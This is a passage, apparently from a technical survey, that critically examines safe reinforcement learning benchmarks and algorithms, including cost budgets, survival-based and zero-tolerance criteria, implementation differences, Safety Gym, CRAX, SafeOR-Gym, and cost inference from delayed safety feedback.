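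The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, and it can be badly wrong if they are not. Twenty-five unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 if they come at the start of an episode, nearly nine times the converted budget, but only about 0.001 if they come at the end. A robot that was safe for the first 370 steps and unsafe for the remaining 630 would still meet the converted budget.

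Whether costs are discounted can change which methods pass. In *SaFormer* (2023), which introduces a method for learning from recorded episodes, the competing methods did about as well as the new one when costs were discounted, but all of them broke the constraint when costs were undiscounted. The undiscounted test had its own budget, 4,300 on most tasks, so the strictness of that budget may explain part of the difference.

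### Survival instead of a running total

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) converts the budget differently, into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.25 for a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99. That would be right if 25 were a discounted total, but it is an undiscounted total over the 1,000 steps of an episode. The budget is therefore 0.025 per step, and the threshold is ten times too loose. The error probably did little harm in the experiments, because both thresholds classify the same steps as safe when each step costs 0 or 1, and the final scores compare undiscounted episode costs with 25.

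Their method does not keep a running total of cost. Each step has a continuation probability of

$$\alpha_t=e^{-\lambda c_t}$$

which multiplies the reward for that step and everything after it. With $\lambda=0.9$, the final setting in their Safety-Gymnasium runs, one unsafe step removes about 59 per cent of the value of the rest of the episode. The simulation itself carries on, and only the credit for later rewards shrinks. The corresponding safety measure is the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen time, which is the average of $e^{-\lambda G}$, where $G$ is the total cost up to that time.

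Survival and average cost can rank policies very differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that the survival measure is applied to whole episodes. A policy with 24 clean episodes and one episode with a cost of 625 scores 0.96, while a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode scores practically zero, although both average 25 per episode. The first policy's score would hardly change if its bad episode had a cost of 25 rather than 625, because survival is already close to zero at 25. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a single survival statistic cannot limit average cost in general, even in a problem with two states and two actions. They recommend survival for limits that don't work like a budget, such as limits on the forces on a walking body.

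They tested two algorithms of this kind, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a million training steps. The overall comparison uses the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of results before averaging. This is a sensible way to keep a few lucky runs from inflating a return. With costs, the discarded quarter contains the worst safety failures. The effect is visible even in a rough version calculated from the average cost on each task:

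| Algorithm | Average cost over all eight tasks | Average over the middle four |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 22.2 | 19.7 |
| VT-MPO | 48.3 | 5.9 |
| AS-SAC | 59.5 | 21.0 |

CPO has the lowest cost of the three algorithms by the plain average, but VT-MPO has the lowest by the trimmed average. The rankings differ because both new algorithms had costs above 300 on CarButton. Milosevic and colleagues report that failure separately and discuss it at length, but it has almost no effect on the trimmed average. The plain average is not a good test of safety either, because CPO's is under 25 even though CPO exceeded the budget on two of the eight tasks.

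### The same algorithm in different code

A benchmark tests particular implementations of algorithms, and two implementations of the same algorithm can behave quite differently. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, a third library called RL-Safety-Algorithms, and the original code for FOCOPS, a relative of CPO. They ran all of them with a budget of 25 on four navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. For PointGoal1, the table gives return as a share of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the budget. It also gives an overall score, which is average return divided by average cost over the ten tasks.

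| Algorithm | Code | Return | Cost | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 0.81 | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.28 | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
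| PPO-Lagrangian | OpenAI | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.56 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| FOCOPS | Original | 0.81 | 1.53 | 0.39 |

Within SafePO, the overall scores of the four algorithms differ by at most 0.13, but the scores of the three versions of CPO differ by up to 0.39. CPO scores higher than TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO and lower in the other two libraries, so the choice of library can determine which algorithm looks better. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian fails with SafePO's code, at a cost of about 37, and passes with OpenAI's code, which has a cost of about 19 and a higher return.

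Ji and colleagues argue from the comparison that SafePO matches or outperforms the other code, and by the overall score it does. But that score has no pass-or-fail line. Half of PPO's return at half the budget scores the same as all of PPO's return at the full budget. Under the constrained problem, the second result is twice as good, because both meet the budget and it has twice the return. The older code does better when we count how many of the four navigation tasks each agent completed within budget. OpenAI's TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget on three tasks and SafePO's on one, while OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian met it on all four and SafePO's on two.

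The comparison also bears on CPO's poor results in 2019. On the four navigation tasks, CPO's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the budget with OpenAI's code and 1.1 to 1.8 times with SafePO's. Neither version met the budget on any task, but OpenAI's code may be much of the reason the violations Ray and his co-authors saw were so large.

### Zero tolerance

For some kinds of harm, any positive budget is the wrong requirement. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a robot working near people has no acceptable number of collisions, and that a positive budget mixes up the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. They score agents by how often an episode passes with no violation at all:

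$$\text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe return}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0]$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode $i$. The safe return, which they call safe reward, counts an episode with any violation as zero.

Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, changes CPO's update. When CPO cannot meet the budget within its trust region, it spends the whole update on reducing cost. SB-TRPO asks for only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available and uses what room is left to raise return:

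$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^{*}\big)$$

Here $c_k^{*}$ is the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. Setting $\beta=1$ recovers CPO, and the main experiments use $\beta=0.75$.

Wagner and colleagues explain CPO's difficulty with a small example. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is unsafe and another is safe and earns a reward. The best policy is to enter and act safely. CPO can reduce cost faster by also making the agent enter less often, so the agent never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start, and CPO never finds the best policy.

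The experiments covered seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks: two velocity tasks and five level 2 versions of Circle, Goal and Push with the Point or Car robot. Ten existing algorithms each had five runs of 20 million steps, using SafePO's default settings except for a budget of zero. The table shows results for level 2 of Goal with the Point robot. The last column, the average cost of an episode that contains a violation, can be calculated from the other columns.

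| Algorithm | Safety probability | Safe return | Average return | Average cost | Cost per unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 | 56 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 88 | 133 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 | 79 |
| CUP | 0.15 | 0.95 | 7.2 | 110 | 129 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 | 81 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 66 |
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | −2.5 | 8.7 | 73 |

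CPO and the related C-TRPO were the safest but did worst at the task. In videos of the same task with the Car robot, both stayed away from the area with the goals and hazards. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian drove to goals but did little to avoid hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian was fairly safe but almost useless. SB-TRPO offered the best compromise on this task, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation, so it was not close to zero tolerance. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method was nearly perfect on the harder tasks, and they advise adding safeguards at deployment.

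The new scores also have flaws. Safety probability treats an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with 600, which is reasonable for collisions with people but less so for briefly crossing the edge of a painted circle. Safe return counts each unsafe episode as zero, so when returns are negative, unsafe episodes can raise the score. CPO's safe return is higher than its average return for this reason, since zero is better than a return of −1.5.

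The test may be unfair to the older algorithms, most of which were built for positive budgets. SafePO's default settings were not chosen for a zero budget. At that budget the Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and it started from the default of 0.001. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had already failed to eliminate violations in AutoCost's zero-budget runs. SB-TRPO was designed for a zero budget, and its $\beta$ was chosen after a light search between 0.6 and 0.9.

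Wagner and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They retrained four of the older algorithms with a budget of 15 and scored them the same way. Each cell gives safe return, then safety probability. RCPO is another method that adjusts a penalty during training.

| Algorithm | Goal, budget 0 | Goal, budget 15 | Swimmer velocity, budget 0 | Swimmer velocity, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 / 0.79 | −0.18 / 0.82 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
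| RCPO | −0.01 / 0.85 | 1.0 / 0.71 | 7.0 / 0.67 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| CPO | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.29 / 0.69 | −3.8 / 0.99 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 / 0.88 | 1.2 / 0.66 | −18 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.009 |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 / 0.68 | | 48 / 0.98 | |

On Goal, the looser budget removes most of SB-TRPO's advantage. C-TRPO, which performed very poorly under the tighter budget, reaches a safe return of 1.2 and a safety probability of 0.66, and its difference from SB-TRPO is smaller than the spread between runs. On the swimmer task, the looser budget brings safety probability close to zero, because an agent allowed 15 steps of speeding will speed a little in nearly every episode. That behavior is sensible under the budget, but any speeding makes an episode count as unsafe.

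Wagner and colleagues conclude that a positive budget reduces safety without a matching gain in reward. Their results support this on the swimmer task but not on Goal. Their better argument against a positive budget is that finding the right one takes effort. They estimate that learning requires about 17 in violations on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks, and the amount also varies with the algorithm. SB-TRPO used the same $\beta$ on every task. Someone who needs zero violations would reasonably prefer a method that doesn't require searching for the right training budget.

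But that person would judge the finished policy, regardless of which budget produced it. A fairer comparison would tune each older algorithm's training budget and multiplier settings within a fixed amount of computing time, tune SB-TRPO's $\beta$ within the same limit, and then score all of them on violation-free episodes. The reverse test, at the usual budget of 25, is impossible because SB-TRPO has no setting for a positive budget.

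## How hazard layout and task type spread or bunch the results

Giving the older algorithms a looser training budget removed most of SB-TRPO's lead on Goal but widened it on the swimmer task, so the effect of the budget depended on the task. The gap between the algorithms' results depends on where the hazards are, what the robot can sense of them, and how hard the robot is to control.

### What changes between level 1 and level 2

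According to its *Goal* page, Safety-Gymnasium places each object uniformly at random in a square. At level 1, the square is 3 metres on a side and holds eight hazards and one vase, which incurs no cost when hit. At level 2, it is 4 metres on a side and holds ten hazards and ten vases, all of which incur a cost.

Ray and colleagues describe level 2 as very dense in unsafe elements, but the hazards themselves are sparser than in level 1. They fall from 8/9 = 0.89 per square metre to 10/16 = 0.63. The larger square also makes trips longer, which roughly cancels this out. A straight trip of length $\ell$ through an area $A$ with $n$ hazards of radius $R$ crosses about

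$$\frac{n}{A}\times 2R\times \ell$$

of them. Two random points in a square are on average about 0.52 side lengths apart, or 1.56 metres at level 1 and 2.09 metres at level 2. With a radius of 0.2 metres, that makes 0.56 hazards per trip at level 1 and 0.52 at level 2. The added difficulty therefore comes largely from the vases.

The results of Ji and colleagues fit this estimate. With the Point robot, unconstrained PPO earned almost the same return at both levels (26.3 and 26.4), but its cost rose from 48 to 159. If its time in hazards fell in proportion to their density, hazards would account for about 34 of the 159 and vases for the other 125. Vases may add so much cost because a robot can push one along and incur a cost at every step, whereas it soon drives out of a hazard. A drop in return at level 2 is thus weak evidence that an algorithm handles dense hazards poorly.

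The level number predicts cost even less reliably in other tasks. PPO's cost rises at level 2 for all five robots in Goal, but for only four of the ten robot-task combinations in Button and Push. In Push with the Car robot, it falls from 181 to 47.

The robot has 16 lidar readings for each kind of object. Each reading covers 22.5 degrees and has a range of 3 metres. The corners are 2.1 metres from the centre at level 1 and 2.8 metres at level 2, so a robot in the middle can sense the whole arena. The simulator fills in the readings by looping over the objects rather than tracing rays, so a vase can't hide a hazard behind it. But the readings are coarse. At a distance of 2 metres, each one spans about 0.8 metres, twice the width of a hazard.

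### Results by level and robot

Ray and colleagues' 2019 results show how much the gaps between algorithms depend on the level. Each cell lists return, then violation, both relative to unconstrained PPO and averaged over nine environments.

| Level | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 / 0.034 | 0.509 / 0.024 | 0.946 / 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.126 / 0.019 | 0.153 / 0.013 | 0.621 / 0.428 |

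TRPO-Lagrangian leads PPO-Lagrangian by 0.155 at level 1 but by only 0.027 at level 2. With three training runs per environment, the level 2 gap is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

CPO's lower violation score at level 2 of Goal is probably an effect of the scale, since PPO exceeds the budget by much more at level 2 than at level 1. Going by the PPO costs that Ji and colleagues measured for the Point robot, CPO's score of 0.757 at level 1 is about 18 unsafe steps over budget, and its score of 0.428 at level 2 is about 57.

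Changing the robot matters as much as changing the level. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return is 0.348 with Point, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo, even though Doggo trained for 100 million steps and the others for 10 million. Ray and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches Doggo to walk, and that constrained methods make progress with Point, which doesn't need to walk. The failure appears when a constrained method has to train a robot that must also learn to walk. A plausible reason is that a robot that can't yet walk stumbles into hazards, and the penalty grows until standing still is the best available policy, but the experiments don't test this.

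Returns also bunch at the low end in Ji and colleagues' CarGoal results. The eight constrained algorithms have returns from 1.0 to 27.5 at level 1, but only from 0.1 to 3.6 at level 2. PPO's return is over 31 at both levels.

### Velocity tasks and navigation tasks

Ji and colleagues report that every constrained algorithm stays within the budget on the velocity tasks, with negligible differences in return. On navigation tasks, which are more random, they found that performance oscillated and results varied more between algorithms. The table shows some of their results for the eight constrained algorithms, with return as a share of PPO's.

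| Task | Algorithms within budget | Lowest to highest return |
|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 8 | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 7 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 8 | 0.27 to 0.51 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 6 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| PointGoal1 | 4 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| CarGoal1 | 4 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 5 | −0.04 to 1.19 |
| PointButton1 | 1 | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The algorithms met the budget in 44 of 48 cases on the six velocity tasks, but in only 73 of 160 on the 20 navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian accounted for two of the four misses on velocity tasks, averaging a cost of about 60 on HumanoidVelocity, more than twice the budget, and going slightly over on HalfCheetahVelocity. The other two misses were by PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on SwimmerVelocity.

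The differences in return are not all "negligible" either. On HopperVelocity, the returns of the best three algorithms are within half a per cent of each other, but on SwimmerVelocity, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier reaches 91 per cent of PPO's return and the next best algorithm within the cost budget reaches only 66 per cent.

Algorithms get similar results on velocity tasks partly because most of them can find the same safe solution, which is to slow down. The cost in these tasks also depends on the agent's speed at the same step, whereas a navigating robot has to connect a coarse lidar reading with a cost several steps later, in a layout it has never seen. Training on a single fixed layout would show how much of the scatter in navigation results comes from random layouts rather than the other differences.

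### Zero cost without doing the task

In AntPush1, the four-legged Ant has to push a box to a goal among hazards. Safe reinforcement learning appears to work very well on this task. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms have a cost of exactly zero and FOCOPS has a cost of 0.7, compared with 48 for PPO.

This is because the constrained agents hardly do the task, and a robot that stays away from the hazards has no cost. The constrained algorithms' returns are between −0.14 and 0.15, and PPO's is only 0.46. If getting the box to the goal earns a bonus of 1, as reaching a goal does in the Goal task, even PPO earns less than half the bonus for one delivery in a whole episode. DoggoGoal2 is similar, with all eight algorithms well within budget and none earning even 1 per cent of PPO's return.

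Normalising by PPO's return makes it harder to see how low and close together these returns are. RCPO ranks first on this task with a return of 0.15, only 0.01 above TRPO-Lagrangian. After normalising, the two score 0.33 and 0.30, which look like respectable results with a meaningful gap between them.

Unconstrained PPO is also a poor estimate of the best achievable return. A constraint can't raise that maximum, yet five of the eight constrained algorithms achieved higher returns than PPO on PointCircle1, and RCPO achieved 5.3 times PPO's return on PointPush1 while staying within budget. PPO was evidently far from the best unconstrained policy in those tasks, so a score of 1.0 has no clear meaning there.

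### What frequent hazards make easy

Agents in Safety Gym often take unsafe steps. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, Point and Car agents collected 30 episodes between updates. PPO's cost on PointGoal1 was 48 per episode, so a batch of 30 contains over 1,400 unsafe steps. Each update therefore has many examples for estimating where costs come from.

That suits on-policy algorithms such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms without a replay buffer, a store of past experience, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". For this reason, they considered methods with a memory or a learned model of the environment especially interesting.

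Suppose instead that only one episode in 1,000 contains a dangerous event, which has a cost of 500. About 97 per cent of 30-episode batches would contain no such event, and a run of 10 million steps would contain about ten. An algorithm with a replay buffer could learn from those ten repeatedly, while an on-policy algorithm would use each one once. The average cost per episode would be only 0.5, so an agent that learned nothing about the danger would still stay within the cost budget.

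Ray and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. Their constrained agents incurred costs throughout training, yet TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was about a quarter of PPO's. But they didn't vary the rarity of hazards alone, so they didn't test the prediction that rare hazards would change the ranking. It isn't obvious that replay would do better, since an algorithm can also overfit to ten unrepresentative accidents.

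### CRAX: more tasks and more kinds of cost

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built *CRAX*, a newer benchmark with a wider range of tasks. It runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. They trained PPO and seven safe algorithms on eight tasks at three levels, and averaged each result over ten runs. Each run lasted 500 million steps, fifty times as long as Point's training in 2019.

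CRAX has five types of cost. Breaking a speed limit, touching the floor with a restricted foot and leaving the permitted area all have one-or-zero costs by default. The cost of standing too tall under a low ceiling grows with the excess height. Solid obstacles cost a fixed amount on contact, and a round hazard that the robot can enter costs

$$c_t=c_{\text{prox}}\,\max\!\big(0,\;1-d_i/r_i\big)$$

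where $d_i$ is the distance to the hazard's centre, $r_i$ is its radius and $c_{\text{prox}}$ is a weight. Unlike in Safety Gym's raw cost, the maximum doesn't depend on the size of the hazard.

However, the budget is still 25 everywhere. With a weight of 1, driving straight through a round hazard incurs half the cost it would under an indicator, so the budget allows twice as many crossings. Episode lengths also vary, from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step incurs a cost of 1, the same budget allows 12.5 per cent of steps to be unsafe in a 200-step robot-arm reaching task, but only 1.25 per cent in a 2,000-step velocity task.

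In the results below, a win means the highest return among algorithms with a cost under 25.

| Algorithm | Wins at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total wins | Share of environments within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 79% |
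| PPO with fixed penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

P3O raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, CRPO switches between improving return and reducing cost, and PPO-Sauté lets the agent observe how much of its budget is left. P3O wins most often but exceeds the budget in more than a quarter of environments. PPO-Lagrangian stays within budget in almost all of them but rarely wins.

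Some wins depend on tiny differences in cost. At level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Allowing one extra unit of cost would change three of the 24 winners, leaving P3O with eight wins and FOCOPS and CRPO with five each. One of P3O's wins also means little, because the return was only 0.1. It came at the hardest level of a task where a six-legged robot must keep its feet off the ground, and the return at the easiest level was 16.6.

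Other environments don't test safety much. Unconstrained PPO stayed within the budget on the low-ceiling task at level 1 and on an obstacle path for a walking robot at levels 1 and 2. On the low-ceiling task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 and PPO earned 5,230, even though PPO-Lagrangian's average cost never exceeded the budget during training. Its multiplier starts at zero and should have stayed there except when single runs briefly exceeded the budget. With a multiplier of zero, PPO-Lagrangian is the same algorithm as PPO, so the gap probably reflects chance or details of the code more than the handling of the constraint.

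Tomilin and colleagues found that FOCOPS did best on navigation and the robot arm, and worst on walking tasks. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian were almost level in Ji and colleagues' version of humanoid velocity, but in Tomilin and colleagues' version at level 1, FOCOPS earned 228 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443, so velocity tasks don't always bunch the results. It is unclear whether task type or tuning explains the gap.

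The advantage on navigation looks fragile too. Unlike FOCOPS, the other leading algorithms use PPO's clip setting, which limits how far an update can change the policy. Its default of 0.3 came from a codebase tuned for unconstrained locomotion. The table shows returns at level 1 when the team changed only that setting, with three runs each.

| Task | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian, 0.3 then 0.1 | PPO with PID, 0.3 then 0.1 | P3O, 0.3 then 0.1 |
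|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 36.8 | 33.9, 37.2 | 34.0, 37.3 | 34.3, 37.4 |
| Push | 50.3 | 25.3, 81.2 | 31.4, 81.4 | 34.0, 82.1 |
| Robot arm | 112.9 | 38.0, 108.7 | 48.8, 94.6 | 28.9, 116.4 |

At 0.1, FOCOPS loses its lead on Goal and Push and has no clear lead with the robot arm. It might do better with its own tuning, since changing one of its parameters raised its return on Push from 53 to 71 in a separate test. The main results aren't enough to conclude that FOCOPS suits navigation better. Costs mostly stayed close to 25 throughout, so the setting affected how well the agents did the task more than how safe they were.

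The number of runs also affects the width of the confidence interval. Averaged over the level 1 tasks, the 95 per cent interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three runs and 22 per cent with five. On Push and the robot arm, the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to give similar results.

Tomilin and colleagues also retrained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced return by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. They varied the budget only for this algorithm, so the test shows the trade-off but not whether the ranking of algorithms would change. They also compared on-policy and off-policy methods at the usual budget, and neither type was better overall. A Lagrangian version of SAC, which uses a replay buffer, met the budget on all four tasks they tried. Its return was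 far higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on the low-ceiling task but lower on Goal and Ant velocity.

### SafeOR-Gym: comparing agents with the true optimum

Nobody knows the best safe return on AntPush1, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure is due to the task. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending chemicals. The optimisation program Gurobi can solve the deterministic versions exactly while obeying every constraint. For a maintenance problem with random machine failures, it gives an upper bound by computing a plan with the failures supplied in advance.

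The study counts an environment as solved if an algorithm comes within 35 per cent of the optimal reward with a constraint violation below 25. Of the eight environments in the main results, no algorithm solved blending or two production-scheduling problems, but at least one algorithm solved each of the other five. Much better plans exist for the three unsolved problems, so low scores on them reflect a real shortfall.

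Gurobi's result is not quite a fair reference, because Gurobi has to satisfy every constraint while the agents may violate them up to a cost budget of 25. An agent could in principle beat the "optimal" reward by breaking constraints. The budget is also hard to interpret. The power-station problem has 24 hourly steps, so if each step had a cost of zero or one, every policy would stay within the budget. The actual costs combine several kinds of violation, and no algorithm met the budget in more than five of the eight environments.

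TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. In seven environments no other algorithm beat it on both reward and violation, and it was the best performer in three. To choose the best performer, Ramanujam and colleagues calculated

$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are reward and violation rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each environment. The algorithm that led over the largest range of $\alpha$ won. This avoids choosing a single weight, but one terrible algorithm can distort the scale. If two algorithms have violations of 20 and 60 and a third has 1,020, the first two differ by only 0.04 after rescaling, although one meets the budget and the other doesn't. The study itself warns that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour high-reward methods.

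The machine-failure problem is the closest of these experiments to a test of unpredictable hazards. Two versions of SAC tied for first place without random failures, but TRPO-Lagrangian was best with them, which is the opposite of what the argument for replay buffers implies. The change of winner is weak evidence, though, because most algorithms performed much as before and the experiment didn't vary how rare the failures were.

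Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the three unsolved environments to constraints where a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible, and to delayed feedback. For example, a batch started now can break a storage limit several periods later, and the agent then has to work out which earlier decisions caused the violation.

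## When costs arrive late or must be inferred

Safety Gym assigns a cost at the same step the robot touches something unsafe. In many real settings, feedback on safety arrives later and in less detail. A passenger may complain only after the ride that the driving felt dangerous, and a supervisor may record only that a robot had to be stopped.

Suppose an inspector watches a 1,000-step episode and rejects it for having more than 25 unsafe steps. The agent can infer that at least 26 steps were unsafe, but not which ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible.

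One simple response is to put an episode's whole cost on its last step. Each episode's total stays the same, so the constrained problem does too, but learning becomes much harder. PPO-Lagrangian evaluates an action partly by the costs that follow it, and it usually gives a cost $n$ steps later a direct weight of $(0.99\times 0.95)^n$, which is 0.2 per cent at 100 steps. For more distant costs, the agent depends on its cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current sensor readings. Those readings don't include a count of past unsafe steps, so the critic's input can be the same whether or not the robot has used up its budget.

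### Spreading one cost over many steps

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* moves a late cost to earlier steps without changing the total. The method, RCI for short, works on recorded episodes. A monitor stops an episode at its first unsafe step, which gets a cost of 1, and every other step costs 0. A recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time, then learns to predict the episode's total cost from the steps so far. The new cost of each step is the change in that prediction:

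$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t$$

Here $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. The correction $\delta_t$ is zero except at the last step, where it makes up the difference between the final prediction and the true total. Take a five-step episode in which the robot turns towards a hazard at step 3 and enters it at step 5:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
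| Original cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted total so far | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Change in prediction | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The fatal turn now carries half the cost. The new costs would add up to the right total even with a bad predictor. If the predictions were 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the new costs would be 0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.7, which also add up to 1. But the harmless first step would carry half the cost, because the method doesn't guarantee that costs are assigned to the steps that caused them.

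The guarantee also applies only to undiscounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original cost in the table has a discounted value of 0.66, while the new costs total 0.78. Moving the cost earlier therefore makes the same budget somewhat stricter for an algorithm that constrains discounted cost.

RCI passes the new costs to BCQ-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method that stays close to the recorded actions. The designer has to supply the budget. The experiments covered highway driving, where coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle counted as unsafe, and a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region. Each task had 5,000 recorded episodes from agents that ignored safety.

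The three baselines also used BCQ-Lagrangian. One ignored cost, one used the original cost at the stopping step, and one used a classifier that estimated whether a step belonged to an unsafe episode. The paper reports that violation rates fell roughly fivefold, but it doesn't specify the baseline for that figure. It finds no statistically significant loss of return. On the driving task, with five runs per method, only a large loss would have been significant.

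No baseline learned from complete episodes with a cost at every unsafe step. But the original stopping cost already labels every step of the recorded episodes correctly, since only the last step of each was unsafe. RCI therefore won by giving the critic a cost signal earlier in each episode, not by recovering missing labels. The dense hand-written costs in AutoCost worked in much the same way, but RCI left each episode's total cost unchanged.

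Two further tests on the driving task added errors to the labels. One shifted the stopping point by up to 15 steps, and the other flipped the safety label of 20 per cent of episodes. RCI's violation rate rose less than those of the two baselines that used costs.

The choice of budget makes the main result harder to interpret. For each method, the reported policy is the one with the fewest violations among those trained with budgets from the 10th to the 50th percentile of recorded episode costs. Finding that policy presumably meant running the candidates, which does no harm in a simulator but could on a road. A reader also can't tell how strict the winning budgets were, because an episode costs either 0 or 1 here, so unless the costs were discounted, every percentile is 0 or 1 as well.

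### Marking segments as safe or unsafe

RCI needs a monitor that catches the first unsafe step. An evaluator who gives only a verdict on a stretch of behaviour provides less information. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, designed a method called RLSF for this kind of feedback. It repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The agent collects episodes with its current policy.
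2. An evaluator marks segments of some of these episodes, calling a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A segment can be a single step or a whole episode.
3. A neural network learns to estimate the probability that a given step is safe.
4. Each step costs 1 if that probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise.
5. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy with these costs and a budget from the designer.

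To save the evaluator's time, RLSF only asks about episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states.

The credit problem arises in the third step. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Over 1,000 steps this product is almost zero even when the network rates every step 99 per cent safe, and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. If the same kind of step appears $n_{+}$ times in safe segments and $n_{-}$ times in unsafe ones, the classifier's best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

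$$\frac{n_{+}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}$$

An unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so with enough data its learned cost is always 1. Some harmless steps will also get a cost of 1. For example, if every episode starts in the same corner and 60 per cent of episodes are unsafe, the estimated probability that the corner is safe is only 0.4, so the robot incurs a cost for standing there. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, so any policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

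Chirra and his co-authors tested RLSF on 11 tasks, using a script that produced labels from the true cost. For nine of these tasks, the table compares RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost, often called the oracle. Each cell shows the return, followed by the percentage of unsafe steps if the budget was zero, or the cost per episode otherwise.

| Task | Budget | Each label covers | Oracle | RLSF | RLSF's share of return |
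|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | Whole episode | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 0 | Whole episode | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | Whole episode | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.1% | 76% |
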